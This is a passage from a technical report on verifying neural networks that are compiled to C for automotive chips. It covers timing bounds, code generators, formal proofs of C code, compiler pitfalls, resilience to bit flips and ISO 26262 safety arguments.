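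The scales matter too. An earlier version of this program stored them in floating point and needed 12.1 billion cycles, over 400 times as many. The team switched the scales to fixed-point numbers and replaced the sigmoid and tanh functions with 256-entry lookup tables. The final bound is still 0.8 seconds per audio frame at 80 MHz. At a typical sampling rate of 16 kHz, such frames arrive about every 16 milliseconds, so the paper's claim that the program meets its deadline is hard to accept.

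### ACETONE and its multi-core extension

The best-documented generator of this kind comes from aviation. The original paper, *ACETONE* (2022), describes a generator designed to preserve the trained model's meaning, produce traceable code and allow the timing tool OTAWA to bound that code's WCET. With the code in ONERA's *ACETONE* repository, users can choose the convolution algorithm by name, either six nested loops or one of several matrix products, so a proof can assume the algorithm that actually runs.

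The first version of ACETONE generated C code for a single core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) spread the network's layers over several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*. They chose ordinary cores because, they say, aviation is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators.

They treat the network as a graph in which each layer $v$ is a node with a WCET of $t(v)$, and each edge $(u,v)$ has a delay $w(u,v)$ for copying data between cores. If layer $u$ finishes at time $f_u$, a layer $v$ that needs its output can start at

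$$s_v \geq f_u \ \text{ on the same core}, \qquad s_v \geq f_u + w(u,v) \ \text{ on another core}$$

The scheduler looks for the assignment of layers to cores that finishes earliest. It may repeat a layer on several cores if that is faster than copying the result. Finding the best schedule is NP-complete. For random graphs with 50 nodes, an exact solver took at least 54 minutes on average, while a heuristic that repeats layers came close to the best schedule in at most two minutes.

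The generator then writes one C function per core. To pass on a result, a core copies the data to shared memory and changes a flag, which the receiving core waits for. With four cores, this adds only 24 variables.

The team tested a small network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose later layers form parallel branches:

| Cycles | One core | Four cores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
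| Calculated bound, branching part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, branching part | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two convolutions at the start account for 83% of the bound and have no parallel branches, so all four cores repeat them. The measured total may also be too optimistic, because the branching part saves 86 million cycles, about 4% of the single-core time, and the other layers barely changed.

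These bounds don't apply to the chip used for the measurements. OTAWA has no model of the chip's Cortex-A15 cores, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues compiled the code for an older ARM processor to estimate the relative gain. They also relied on a general safety margin to cover interference between cores, which can be large. Loading the input took 3.4 times as long with four cores active.

Splitting the two large convolutions by output channel would probably help more. The additions for each channel would stay in the same order, so the output bits would not change and existing proofs would still hold. The team leaves such changes to the user.

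### Generators for automotive microcontrollers

Generated C suits automotive microcontrollers such as Infineon's AURIX family, which already run many control functions. The open-source generator emx-onnx-cgen, from the compiler company emmtrix, converts an ONNX file into C with explicit loops, no heap memory and no runtime library. It can store all the weights as constants in flash memory.

The user also chooses the accumulator format. Sums of float32 values stay in float32 by default, with float64 as an option. Float16 values use a float32 accumulator, which allows much tighter error bounds, as explained earlier. According to emmtrix's *New Release* (2026), the order of accumulation is well defined, which the ONNX file alone doesn't guarantee.

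A built-in command compares the C program's outputs with ONNX Runtime's, using random inputs unless the user supplies others. Integer outputs must match exactly, while floating-point outputs may differ by up to 100 units in the last place, or at most about 0.00001 for a score near 1. This test is useful but can't replace a proved error bound. One option makes the C program reproduce known peculiarities of ONNX Runtime, and engineers should switch this option off in the production build unless their specification includes those peculiarities.

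The generator passed about 98% of the official ONNX test suite in March 2026, according to emmtrix's *New Milestone* (2026). That is good evidence of broad operator support, but not strong evidence about any particular vehicle network. On its product page, emmtrix says that suitability for a safety process depends on the project.

The newer AURIX TC4x chips have a vector processor called the Parallel Processing Unit. *Vectorization Made Easy for AURIX™ TC4x* (emmtrix, 2025) describes a second emmtrix tool that rewrites the simple loops for this unit using *intrinsics*, function calls that stand for specific vector instructions. The unit therefore runs the rewritten C, which is harder for a reviewer to read than the original. The engineer has to either prove the rewritten version correct or prove the original correct and show that both compute the same function.

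Carmakers can also use other generators, such as dSPACE's *Neural Net Coder*, which converts ONNX files into C that follows MISRA, a set of coding rules common in the car industry.

### Which networks fit

In *OpTC*, Heidorn, Hannig and colleagues (2024) timed generated float32 code on one 300 MHz core of an AURIX TC387. A network that estimates temperatures inside an electric motor took 2.6 milliseconds. Pruning the network, which removes its least important neurons, reduced this to 1.2 milliseconds with the same error. Pruning changes the function the network computes, so engineers should prune before they verify.

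Even smaller networks run on other automotive chips. In *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers* (2021), two recurrent networks needed 25 and 35 KB of flash and ran in 4 to 11 milliseconds. The table compares some larger examples:

| Network | Weights | Processor | Measured time | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-car steering | 24,000 | Patmos, 50 MHz | – | 83 ms |
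| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 60,000 | Patmos, 50 MHz | – | 752 ms |
| Detecting faults from sound | 264,000 | AURIX TC387, 300 MHz | 3.8 ms | – |
| Noise suppression | 3 million | Patmos, 80 MHz | 357 ms | 805 ms |

All the calculated timing bounds here are for a research processor, and the only result from a car chip doesn't include one. To calculate a bound for its own chip, a carmaker would need a timing analyzer with a model of that chip.

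The sound network does about 264,000 multiplications in 3.8 milliseconds. As a rough estimate, ResNet-50, which needs about four billion, would take around a minute per image at that rate. Its 25 million weights wouldn't fit in the TC387's 10 MB of flash, even at 8 bits each. By contrast, the Qualcomm accelerator in Shin's tests ran an image classifier in under a millisecond. Vector units and faster cores would narrow this gap but are unlikely to close it.

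For tiny networks, an accelerator can be slower than the CPU, because starting it and moving the data take longer than the calculation. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) reports a very large overhead of this kind when a desktop graphics card ran small classifiers for balls and pedestrians. On the CPU, the generated C code ran 1.4 to 11.8 times faster than code from TensorFlow's XLA compiler.

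### Proving memory safety and exact results

Frama-C is a tool for proving properties of C programs. The engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true when the function starts and what will then be true when it ends. Each loop also needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true after every pass. Frama-C turns the contracts and invariants into logical formulas, which automatic provers try to prove.

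In the example layer, the inner loop could have these annotations:

```
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= j <= 10;
    loop invariant -32640*j <= acc - B[i] <= 32640*j;
    loop assigns j, acc;
    loop variant 10 - j; */
```

The first invariant shows that the program never reads outside the arrays. The second rules out overflow. A weight has a magnitude of at most 128 and an input minus its zero point at most 255, so each product has a magnitude of at most 32,640. After ten products, the sum differs from the bias by at most 326,400, so the prover only has to check that every stored bias is at least that far from the overflow limits. The last line shows that the loop ends after ten passes, a bound that timing analysis also requires.

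A stronger contract requires each output of the layer to equal the clamped, rounded sum in the specification. If every layer is proved to meet such a contract, the C program refines the specified integer model, so proofs about that model also hold for the C program. For floating-point code, the contract has to define the rounding or bound its error.

*Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, a student project by Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro, provides contracts for nine ONNX operators, based on Why3 specifications like those in the SONNX work. For a chain of operators that forms LeNet-5, Frama-C proved all 325 formulas in less than a second each on average. The proofs show that the layers never access memory outside their buffers and that their shapes fit together. The students passed all 27 intermediate buffers to the network as arguments because Frama-C couldn't keep track of heap memory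 through so many calls, so static memory helps with proofs as well as timing.

However, the LeNet-5 proof assumes that each real operator meets its contract, because the operators in the chain have contracts but no code. The students fully proved the code of three operators, including matrix multiplication, but left the arithmetic of convolution and all floating-point rounding for later.

### Whole networks in NeuroCodeBench 2.0

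Automatic software verifiers take a C program with an assertion and search for an input that violates it, using the C rules for floating-point arithmetic and without needing handwritten invariants. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

One program asserts that the SoftSign function, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases. As the opening section explained, this is true for real numbers but false in float32. The counterexample depends on how the spacing between float32 numbers changes at 16. Let $u = 2^{-20}$, the spacing between float32 numbers just below 16, and compare the inputs 15 and $15 + 3u$:

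1. The exact denominator for the second input is $16 + 3u$. Above 16, the spacing doubles to $2u$, so this value lies halfway between two float32 numbers, and the tie rule rounds it up to $16 + 4u$.
2. The denominator has now grown by $4u$ and the numerator by only $3u$. The quotient $(15+3u)/(16+4u)$ is slightly less than 15/16, whereas $(15+3u)/(16+3u)$ would be slightly more.
3. The rounded quotient is also below 15/16, which is the result for the smaller input.

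Each software verifier had 15 minutes per program. On average, they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no answer for the rest:

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
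| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

PeSCo's ten false proofs are more dangerous than false alarms because nothing in the result reveals the mistake. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but it often comes with a counterexample that the engineer can run to see that the alarm is false.

Size is the main obstacle. The verifiers solved an average of 42% of the programs containing a single layer with 2 to 10 entries. For complete networks from reinforcement learning, with layers of 64 to 256 neurons, the average fell to 3%, and only CBMC solved any. No verifier solved any of the 35 programs in the hardest category, which consists of networks that estimate how a system's state will evolve.

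Mathematical functions cause many of the wrong answers. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as the exponential to each implementation, so verifiers have to rely on assumptions. CBMC often assumes that such a function can return any number. When Manino and colleagues added source code for the functions from MUSL, an open-source C library, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354. But PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27. A carmaker can avoid the problem by using ReLU or lookup tables. Otherwise, it should verify the same library code that it puts in the vehicle.

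Newer versions of a verifier aren't always better. ESBMC's 2025 release solved 231 programs but gave ten false proofs. The 2026 release gave no false proofs but solved only 114 programs. Engineers should rerun programs with known answers whenever they update a verifier.

The same study's results are somewhat reassuring about the gap between the idealized model and C code. After the team converted competition networks to C, 206 of the 208 properties with known counterexamples were still false. For the other two, the known counterexamples no longer worked.

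In the QNNVerifier work described earlier, software verifiers handled integer networks with hundreds of neurons, but for most networks it makes sense to split the proof into two parts. Deductive tools can prove that each layer's C code matches its specification, and a neural network verifier can prove that the specified model has the required property.

### From C to machine code

The chip runs machine code, so a proof about the C code also depends on the C compiler. The WCET analysis avoids this because it starts from the machine code, but engineers have to repeat it after every build. For the other properties, they have three options.

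A *verified compiler* gives the strongest evidence. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its assembly code behaves as the C source prescribes. As with translation validation, the source must be free of undefined behaviour, so the Frama-C proofs above must come first. CompCert doesn't reorder floating-point operations or generate vector code automatically, which simplifies proofs but makes programs slower. The proof doesn't cover the assembler or linker.

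A *qualified compiler* comes with evidence that it is suitable for safety work under stated conditions. For the AURIX TC4x, HighTec's *The Right Compiler for model based development* (2025) lists a qualification kit for ASIL D. Such a kit typically contains tests, known errors and rules for safe use. It doesn't prove that the compiler is correct, and it covers only the compiler versions and options listed in it.

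The remaining option is *comparison on the target*, which is back-to-back testing of the same C program on a workstation and on the vehicle chip. It can expose a compiler error but can't rule one out.

Compiler options can invalidate a floating-point proof even if the compiler has no bugs. The option `-ffast-math` in GCC and Clang lets the compiler treat floating-point numbers more like real numbers:

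| What the compiler may do | What it undoes |
|---|---|
| Regroup sums | Bounds for a fixed order, and the correction step in Kahan summation |
| Assume that infinite and undefined values never occur | Checks in the C code that look for them |
| Replace division by multiplication with a reciprocal | Exact results for functions such as SoftSign |
| Treat very small numbers as 0 | Error bounds for values near zero |

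Some compilers also use fused multiply-add without `-ffast-math`, so the engineer has to turn that off separately (in GCC and Clang, with `-ffp-contract=off`).

Vector instructions change the order of a sum because each lane adds its own share of the terms. For example, the float32 sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 when evaluated from left to right, because the first 1 is lost in rounding. With two lanes, one adds $2^{24} - 2^{24} = 0$ and the other adds $1 + 1 = 2$, so the result is 2. Compilers normally don't vectorize a floating-point sum like this unless an option allows regrouping, but an engineer can do it explicitly with intrinsics, then write the lane order into the specification and prove the property for that order.

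## Proving resilience to bit flips in memory and logic

A correctly compiled program can still give a wrong answer if the hardware corrupts it while the car is driving. If a bit flips in a weight, the chip no longer computes the function the engineer verified.

The two-weight example with a weight step of 0.01 shows how little it takes. The stored weights are 34 and −31, and the property holds for all four inputs. In binary the weights are 00100010 and 11100001. The table flips each of their 16 bits in turn:

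| Value of the flipped bit | 34 becomes | Property | −31 becomes | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | Holds | −32 | Holds |
| 2 | 32 | Fails | −29 | Holds |
| 4 | 38 | Holds | −27 | Holds |
| 8 | 42 | Holds | −23 | Holds |
| 16 | 50 | Holds | −15 | Holds |
| 32 | 2 | Fails | −63 | Fails |
| 64 | 98 | Holds | −95 | Fails |
| Sign bit | −94 | Fails | 97 | Holds |

Five of the 16 flips break the property. Flipping the second-lowest bit of the first weight breaks it, since 32 × 25 − 31 × 26 = −6, but flipping the sign bit of the second weight does not. Flips in higher bits are usually more damaging, but *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites an earlier study of small quantized networks in which the higher bit was not the more damaging one in a large fraction of the pairs compared.

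A flip is also harmless only within a particular input region. With weights of 34 and 97, the first class wins for every positive input, even when the rival should win.

### Fault models

A fault model states which bits can change, how many change at once and how long the error lasts. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes weight faults, which stay in memory from one image to the next, from neuron faults, which affect temporary values that the next input overwrites. An accelerator has two further kinds of site:

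| Site | How long a transient error lasts | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or bias in memory | Until the program reloads it | Every image, and in a convolution a whole output channel |
| Activation | Until the program overwrites it | One value, and whatever later layers compute from it |
| Accumulator | Until the next output starts | Usually one output of the layer |
| Control signal | Often a single clock cycle | Skipped or misdirected operations, sometimes for many outputs |

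*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiation, voltage fluctuations, timing violations, heat and ageing can cause transient faults. A permanent fault, such as a wire stuck at 0, corrupts every calculation that uses the damaged circuit, and reloading the weights doesn't fix it.

An attacker can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker needs no access to the network's own memory, but *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) notes that attacker and victim must share physical memory. In a vehicle, that could happen if an infotainment app and a perception network use the same memory chips. The choice of method depends on whether faults are random or deliberate, because an attacker looks for the most damaging bit to flip instead of hitting bits at random as radiation does.

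### One flipped bit in int8 and in float32

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a weight stored as 85, or 01010101. Flipping the top bit, which is the sign bit, gives 11010101, or −43. The same flip changes any 8-bit weight by 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight in the layer.

In float32, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into $1.25 \times 2^{124}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{37}$. A single weight that large can outweigh everything else in its layer. Quantization limits this damage but doesn't eliminate it.

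An int8 engine also stores numbers that aren't 8 bits wide. Its biases have 32 bits, so the worst flip changes an accumulator by more than two billion. If a flip turns a right shift of 37 (100101) into 5 (000101), that channel's values become $2^{32}$ times larger, and only the clamp limits the result. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) also treats scales as a target, citing work on defending them against manipulation.

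### How BFAVerifier works

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, which they describe as the first tool to prove that a quantized network keeps a property despite bit flips in its parameters. An *(m, n) attack* changes up to $n$ bits in each of $m$ parameters. The network is tolerant if the property holds for every input in a given region under every such attack.

The obvious method is to build each corrupted network and verify it separately. For $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits, the number of corrupted networks is

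$$\binom{K}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{Q}{i}\right)^m$$

A network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 130,000 parameters. At 8 bits, there are about a million ways to flip one bit, and 21 million ways to flip up to four bits in one parameter. With one flip in each of two parameters, the number rises to about 540 billion. BFAVerifier therefore assumes $m = 1$ and checks many flips of the same parameter together:

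1. It replaces one weight by a symbol that can take any value in an interval. With one flip, 85 can become −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117.
2. It splits the interval by sign, here into [21, 117] and the single value −43. Without the split, the interval from −43 to 117 would include many values that no flip can produce, and bounds are looser for a weight of uncertain sign.
3. It runs SymPoly, an extension of DeepPoly's bound propagation in which weights can have ranges too.
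4. If a range is too wide for a proof, it splits the range at the midpoint and tries each half. Here [21, 117] becomes [21, 69] and [81, 117]. The splitting can continue down to individual values.
5. It collects the parameters that remain unproved and passes them to an exact MILP search.

SymPoly bounds the product of the uncertain weight $w$ and the ReLU output in one step. Let $a^{\leq}$ and $a^{\geq}$ be DeepPoly's lower and upper lines for the ReLU. If $w$ lies in $[w_l, w_u]$, the product lies between these expressions:

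| Sign of the weight | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | $w_l\,a^{\leq}$ | $w_u\,a^{\geq}$ |
| Never positive | $w_l\,a^{\geq}$ | $w_u\,a^{\leq}$ |
| Uncertain | $w_l\,a^{\geq}$ | $w_u\,a^{\geq}$ |

The rest of the network keeps its fixed weights and DeepPoly's usual rules.

In the MILP problem, each unproved parameter $w_i$ has a yes-or-no variable $\delta_i^j$ for each value $w_i^j$ that flips can give it:

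$$\tilde w_i = w_i + \sum_j (w_i^j - w_i)\,\delta_i^j, \qquad \sum_{i,j}\delta_i^j = 1$$

The second equation lets exactly one parameter change. Gurobi then searches for an input and a bit flip that together violate the property. If it finds such a pair, the engineer learns which bit is dangerous and for which input. If it reports that none exists, the network tolerates such flips, unless rounding errors in the solver made the result wrong.

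### What BFAVerifier proved

The tests used MNIST classifiers and ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. They covered up to four bit flips in one parameter.

To compare speed, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer of the MNIST networks. For the 8-bit networks, checking each flip separately took 488 GPU hours, while the symbolic method took 15, making it about 30 times faster. It was only five times faster for the 4-bit networks, which have fewer flips to check. The symbolic method proved about 99.0% of the sampled 8-bit parameters harmless for a single flip and an unaltered image. It proved 95.1% harmless for up to four flips and image changes within a radius of 4.

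These percentages sound better than they are, because one harmful parameter is enough to break the property for the whole network. The next table covers every parameter of the smaller 8-bit networks, with one flip and 20 unaltered images for each network:

| Hidden layers | Images for which every flip is harmless | Images with a harmful flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 11 | 9 |
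| 3 × 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 0 | 20 |

In the last network, bound propagation alone proved that bit flips in 99.9% of the parameters were harmless, but every image still had at least one harmful flip. Zhang and colleagues found that larger networks tend to tolerate flips better, but the last two rows show that size does not reliably predict tolerance.

For two networks with three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, BFAVerifier proved 612 of 720 tasks, found a harmful flip in 20 and timed out on 88. For the ACAS Xu networks, it proved only 14 of 165 tasks, found a harmful flip in 133 and timed out on 18. The ACAS Xu networks are the closest in the study to a vehicle controller with few inputs, so a carmaker can't assume such a controller will tolerate flips without protection.

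The dangerous parameters were more common in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks and in the middle layers of the small MNIST networks, so an engineer can't use a general rule to decide which layer to protect.

### Limits of the result

BFAVerifier covers only faults in stored weights and biases. It also verifies different arithmetic from what an int8 engine runs, because only the parameters are quantized, and the program converts them back to real values and calculates in floating point. Biases have the same width and quantization step as the weights, and the scales can't change. To cover the program on a vehicle accelerator, the tool would need rules for requantization and activation rounding, and for flips in 32-bit biases, multipliers and shifts.

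The largest networks appear only in the sampled tests. For networks with layers of 100 neurons, bound propagation over all parameters took about 34 minutes per task at radii 2 and 4. At that rate per parameter, the largest network, with 6.1 million parameters, would take more than a day for one region. The method can handle convolutions, but Zhang and colleagues expect the bounds to be much looser for them because each shared weight is used in many places.

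The assumption of a single faulty parameter is also questionable for radiation. Ma and Bloom assume in their simulation that 33% of particle strikes flip more than one bit. A strike that flips two neighbouring bits at a random position in a row of 8-bit weights changes two weights about one time in eight. SymPoly can handle several uncertain weights at once, but Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group the huge number of pairs of weights.

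### Fault injection

The usual alternative to proof is fault injection, in which engineers flip bits in a running or simulated network and count how often the output changes. It works for large networks and for any part of the chip that the simulator models. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injected nearly 42 million transient faults into ten int8 image classifiers on a simulated systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass values to their neighbours. The faults affected data registers, accumulators and control signals.

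Between 0.11% and 1.00% of the faults changed the top-scoring class, depending on the network. The average was 0.55%, and ResNet-50 had a rate of 0.34%. Flipping bits in the software's variables instead gave a higher average, 2.98%, because this method misses cases in which the hardware masks the error, for instance by multiplying a corrupted weight by zero.

However, software injection may not overestimate the effect of every fault. In this array, one wrong control bit makes a unit take its neighbour's accumulator value, and the error spreads to every unit below it in the column. Flipping one bit of one output in software can't reproduce that.

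The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) injected 100,000 faults per test into the logic gates of an 8-bit accelerator for satellites. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults produced an incorrect result. This is consistent with Tonetto and colleagues' lower figures because Tedeschi and colleagues count any wrong value written to memory, even if it would not change the label.

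The number of injections depends on the required precision. To estimate a failure rate $p$ within a margin $e$, simple random sampling needs about

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

injections, where $z$ is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With a margin of one percentage point and the worst-case assumption $p = 0.5$, $n$ is about 16,600, and a study may need that many for each bit position in each layer. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce the number by injecting more faults into the ranges of values where the outcome is harder to predict. For activation faults in a small classifier, their method needed 34,934 injections, compared with 740,354 for an earlier statistical method and 9.4 million for an exhaustive test. They tested it only in float32 and leave integer formats for future work.

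Sampling random bit flips can measure an average failure rate but can't show that no critical bit exists. ResNet-50 has about 200 million weight bits at 8 bits per weight. If exactly one is critical, 100,000 random flips have a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting it. If none of those flips causes a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%, which still allows about 6,000 critical bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* describes a more thorough test that flips every parameter bit in turn and measures accuracy on a validation set, though a flip could still cause failures on inputs outside that set.

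An average error rate may be all an engineer needs for random transient faults in the logic. A corrupted weight, however, persists and can cause repeated errors until the program reloads it. An average rate is also of little use for assessing resilience to an attacker.

### Activation and datapath faults

No published verifier seems to cover activation, accumulator or control faults as thoroughly as BFAVerifier covers parameter faults, but engineers could still use existing verifiers for some of these faults.

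The stored output of a neuron in an int8 layer is always one of 256 values, even after a fault. An engineer can let that output take any of the 256 values, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and run ordinary bound propagation. If this proves the property, no fault confined to that neuron can violate it, whether the fault is in a weight, a product, the accumulator, the requantization step or the stored activation. The range must include values that a fused ReLU would normally exclude, because a bit can flip in memory after the clamp. The proof also assumes that all later operations read the same corrupted value.

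For the network with 130,000 parameters, this takes 500 runs, one for each hidden neuron. But a range of 256 values is very wide, so a proof will succeed only where the margin is large or the neuron has little influence. It can never succeed for the scores in the output layer, since a fault there can directly give the rival class the highest score. Those few values need hardware protection or a repeated calculation.

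Control faults are harder to handle. To cover the fault that spreads down a column, the engineer would have to let every output that the affected units compute take any value. This requires knowing how the compiler assigns outputs to units, which vendors rarely publish. A control fault can also make the chip hang, and a proof about output values doesn't cover that.

### Hardware protection

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word. In Tedeschi and colleagues' design, 7 check bits for every 32 data bits make it possible to correct one flipped bit and detect two. A circuit called a scrubber regularly reads the memory and repairs single errors before a second one can occur in the same word. According to *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, such protection isn't always available because of its cost, and it typically can't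 correct several flipped bits.

In simulations, Ma and Bloom injected bursts of bit flips into small regression networks. Error-correcting memory made the interval between repairs 1.62 times longer when the network's error was allowed to rise by 5%, but only 1.07 times longer when it was allowed to rise by 50%.

Duplicated execution protects the logic. Automotive microcontrollers often run two cores in lockstep, where both execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. The satellite accelerator can similarly split its grid of processing units in two. Both halves compute the same outputs, one clock cycle apart, and the accelerator repeats the calculation if they differ. It also has three copies of its controller and uses the output that at least two of them produce. Together with error-correcting codes on the memory interface, these measures reduced the share of injected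 faults that caused incorrect results to between 0.20% and 0.25%. They increased the accelerator's area by 15%, and splitting the grid cut throughput by about half. One repetition takes a fixed amount of time, which makes it easier to plan for deadlines.

Duplication doesn't protect the weights, though. The satellite accelerator sends the same weights to both halves, so a weight corrupted in memory makes both halves compute the same wrong result. The memory needs its own protection, or a proof that bit flips in it are harmless.

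A cheaper method is to add a checksum to each matrix product. The sum of a layer's accumulators must equal the product of the inputs with the column sums of the weight matrix:

$$\sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}x_j = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i W_{ij}\Big)x_j$$

In floating point, this comparison needs a tolerance, but in an int8 layer any difference means there is a fault, as long as no sum saturates. If the column sums are computed from the original weights, the check also detects a bit flip in a single weight whenever the corresponding input is nonzero after subtracting its zero point.

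Range checks compare each activation with the values seen during testing and clip it or raise an alarm if it falls outside their range. They work best against the huge values that exponent flips cause in floating point. In an int8 network, the clamp already limits every value, so range checks detect fewer faults. Bound propagation could make the check stricter by proving the range that each neuron can reach without a fault. For inputs in the verified region, a value outside that range would always indicate a fault.

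### A worked failure rate

ISO 26262 evaluates random hardware failures with three numbers. Engineers state failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours.

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric: share of the failure rate that can't cause the hazard with one undetected fault | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Latent fault metric: share of the remaining rate that doesn't stay hidden until a second fault occurs | 60% | 80% | 90% |
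| Rate of dangerous random hardware failures | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |

The last limit applies to all the hardware that can cause the hazard, taken together, so the memory that holds the weights may use only part of that limit.

Take the network with 130,000 parameters, which occupies 1.04 million bits, and assume a rate of 1,000 FIT per million bits. This figure is purely illustrative. For comparison, Tedeschi and colleagues cite a rate for low Earth orbit that works out at about 21,000 FIT per million bits. The raw rate for the weights is then 1,040 FIT. Assume also that error-correcting memory handles 99% of the faults:

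| Parameters not proved harmless | Without error correction | With error correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no proof) | 1,040 FIT | 10.4 FIT |
| 5% | 52 FIT | 0.52 FIT |
| 0.1% | 1.04 FIT | 0.01 FIT |

Without a proof, the engineer has to count every bit flip as dangerous, and the estimated failure rate from the weights alone exceeds the 10 FIT limit even with error correction. If flips in 95% of the parameters are proved harmless, the estimate falls to 0.52 FIT. This is still cautious, because the engineer counts all eight bits of each unproved parameter as dangerous when perhaps only one is.

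The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The proof covers every input that the network can receive in operation. A parameter counts as harmless only if it is harmless in every region, so the 99% or more that BFAVerifier proved for single images can't go straight into the table. Covering all inputs may be feasible for a controller with five inputs, but not for a camera network.
- Each fault changes only one parameter, and by no more bits than the proof allows.
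- All parameters are equally likely to suffer a fault, and error correction works as well for the dangerous ones as for the rest.
- The verified arithmetic matches the chip's.
- The proved property rules out the hazard.
- The engineer adds separate rates for scales, activations, accumulators and control logic.
- Faults don't accumulate. If the car never reloaded or repaired its weights over 10,000 hours of operation, about one car in 100 would have a flipped bit at the assumed raw rate, and about one in 18,500 would have at least two. Two flips that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so the car should reload its weights from a protected copy at every start, for example.

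Engineers can also estimate the share of faults that are dangerous by fault injection, currently the only practical way to do so for transient faults in the logic. In Tonetto and colleagues' tests, an average of 0.55% of such faults changed the label, which would make the estimated dangerous fault rate about 180 times lower than the raw fault rate. The estimate holds only for faults and images like those in the test.

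The FIT calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose bits at random. But BFAVerifier's list of unproved parameters contains every parameter that a single-parameter attack could exploit within the verified regions. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the listed parameters, which could be as few as 0.01% of the network.

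## Building the safety argument from model proof to vehicle

A carmaker's safety team presents its evidence to an independent assessor as an *assurance argument*, a structured explanation of why the system is acceptably safe. A proof about a neural network supports one part of this argument. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building an argument for each project, and the carmaker has to work out and justify the individual steps.

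### The premises

Let $x$ be the stored input that reaches the network, $g$ the function in the arithmetic specification, $e$ the function that the engine's instructions define, and $\mathrm{run}(x)$ the output that the chip produces. For every $x$ in the region $D$, the argument is

$$\mathrm{run}(x) = e(x) = g(x) \in S$$

The verifier shows that $g(x)$ lies in the safe set $S$. Showing that $e(x) = g(x)$ requires evidence that the specification contains the engine's real scales and rounding rules, and that the compiler translated them correctly. Whether $\mathrm{run}(x) = e(x)$ depends on the hardware. If either equality holds only within a tolerance, the proved margin has to cover that tolerance.

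| Premise | Acceptable evidence | Usual gap | What a reviewer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property covers the inputs that the chip receives | A region stated in stored integers, after all preprocessing | The region describes images before resizing and input rounding | The bytes of several real inputs, with a check that they lie in the region |
| The verifier is sound for the specified arithmetic | A soundness proof, or an independent check of each result | The proof assumes real arithmetic, or relies on solver tolerances | The verifier's version, settings and assumptions about rounding |
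| The specification matches the engine | Scales and multipliers read from the finished engine | The vendor's tool chose different scales | The engine's hash in the specification and in the vehicle |
| The compiler preserved the function | Translation validation, proved C code, or exact comparison of every layer | Accuracy tests only | The compared layers, the test inputs and the tolerances |
| The chip executes the engine correctly | Tests on the production chip, and the runtime's certificate and safety manual | Tests on a development computer | The chip, driver and kernels that the test used |
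| Hardware faults are rare enough or harmless | Failure-rate analysis, memory protection, fault injection, or a proof of tolerance | The analysis covers weights but leaves out scales and control logic | Every fault site, with its share of the failure rate |

The argument should state which premises are proved and which are only tested. A proof for every input in $D$ provides much less assurance if the compiler was tested on only a thousand images.

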